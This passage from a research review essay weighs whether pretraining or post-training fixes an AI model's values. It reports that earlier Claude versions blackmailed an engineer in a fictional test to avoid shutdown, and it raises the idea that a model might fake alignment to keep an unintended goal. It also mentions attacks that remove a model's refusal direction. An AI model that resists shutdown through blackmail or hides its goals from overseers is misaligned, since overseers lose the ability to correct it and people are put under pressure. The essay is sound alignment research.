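The models with reflections lost the most resistance to attacks when the researchers removed the refusal direction or changed the format. They had more resistance to begin with, but Minder and colleagues also suggest that training on moral comments may give a model a cleaner internal representation of harm, which would be easier to find and remove. Putting values into pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to such attacks, although in an earlier test on other models, a combination of filtering, rewriting, refusals and warning tags kept refusals almost unchanged after a similar attack.

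Mixing a few safety conversations into the chemistry data restored both refusals and values. The result without those conversations is harder to interpret, because the chemistry training also made the models worse at answering with a letter. In the model with early reflections, the total probability of the four answer letters fell from 60% to 14%. Its score on the constitution test was 40% with the usual method, but about 56% when the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer. Much of the apparent loss of values therefore came from the model's difficulty with the answer format.

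Minder and colleagues conclude that values sit deeper in the model than refusals do. The evidence fits this, but the two kinds of test also differed. The model had to write a safe response while someone was trying to prevent it to pass a refusal test, while passing a values test only meant giving the better option a higher probability than the others. A model could lose the habit of refusing and still rank honesty above deception, even if it didn't behave honestly.

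Even the multiple-choice answers needed correction, because these small models chose the first option about 95% of the time, regardless of its content. The researchers presented each constitution question with its options in four orders and added up the probabilities for each answer, which cancels the position bias and reveals a weaker preference among the answers. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a user who asked one of them for a decision would mostly get the first option. *Alignment Pretraining* also relied on multiple choice, because its models couldn't handle long tasks with tools. Neither experiment showed whether a model would act on its values when it had something to gain by abandoning them.

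### A value that washed out

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training rarely covers, which makes the effects of training on it easier to trace. They wrote roughly 3,000 documents linking this concern with being a helpful, harmless and honest AI. The documents were written as institutional reports and presented animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, without telling the reader to care about it.

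The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and another copy on questions and answers with a similar message. On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, scored by another AI model, the copy trained on documents got 77% and the other got 40%. The improvement extended to compassion for humans, which the documents hadn't mentioned. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a better format.

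The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples of requests and answers. The effect of the documents about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* survived two million conversations, but even the smallest set of those documents had about 100 times as many tokens as the animal documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also began with a finished model and used LoRA instead of training all the weights, so their experiment resembles the late stages of development more than pretraining. It still suggests that a few thousand documents may not be enough to instil a lasting value.

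### Reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that learned from example text at every stage. Commercial developers also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, which neither of the pretraining experiments used.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the best evidence from a company's own models. They investigated why earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hadn't covered software agents with tools. In such unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what pretraining text had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character.

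To change those expectations, the researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. They then trained it on a general set of conversations. A large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Stories alone also helped, although they weren't about blackmail. Fiction had little effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, and the difference may come from model size or story quality.

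The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started from several versions of a smaller Claude model with different levels of alignment, and the better-aligned versions stayed ahead throughout. All the training rewarded harmless behavior, though, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would reward something else, such as finishing a programming task, in situations where cheating earns more reward.

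There are reasons to expect worse results from such a test. Minder and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2026) as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment, and they list the survival of persona binding as an open problem. They also note that some companies already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In the shipping experiments, documents about the charter also helped much less after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples.

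### Whether pretraining or post-training decides

The case for pretraining as the foundation is partly that developers can't write post-training conversations for every situation, so a model will often have to rely on what it learned earlier. The blackmail tests show this happening in a commercial model. In addition, two models pretrained on different text and then given identical post-training made misaligned choices 9% and 34% of the time. Minder and colleagues also found that varying the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% had little effect on values, while early reflections gave an advantage at every level.

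Pretraining might also affect what a model learns from later rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* raises the possibility that a model picks up an unintended goal early in post-training and then pretends to be aligned to keep it. A model that starts closer to the intended values may be less likely to do so, though the paper does not test this.

However, the effect of the reflections was barely visible before post-training and depended on post-training that matched them. Documents about a developer's model spec also worked better with demonstrations than alone. Small amounts of later data can also outweigh a great deal of pretraining. Training on three kinds of bad advice undid the effect of pretraining on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI. Conversely, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned actions from 22% to about 1% with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant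 gives a user thoughtful advice about an ethical problem.

The content of those conversations mattered more than their number. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%, although the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the assistant's values reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as many tokens of these examples reduced it to about 1%. The advice conversations matched that lower rate with far less data and looked much less like the test, so their effect is more likely to extend to new situations. Good post-training can therefore teach reasons as well as actions, which weakens the argument that only pretraining can affect behaviour beyond the demonstrated cases.

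The two positions conflict less if pretraining determines which characters are available and post-training determines how strongly the assistant draws on each. On that view, better pretraining text improves the result of suitable post-training and protects against some of its gaps, but can't make up for post-training that favors other characters. Current evidence supports this modest role, but not the claim that pretraining data alone can instill a lasting disposition, because every lasting benefit in these experiments appeared in a model that had also been through favorable or at least harmless later training.

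A stronger test would combine several pretraining corpora with several kinds of post-training, including reinforcement learning that rewards success at ordinary tasks, and then measure what the models do as agents when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost an estimated $35,000, so testing every combination of four corpora and four kinds of post-training would cost at most about $560,000 with models of that size. However, such models may be too weak for the agent tasks, and larger ones would cost far more.
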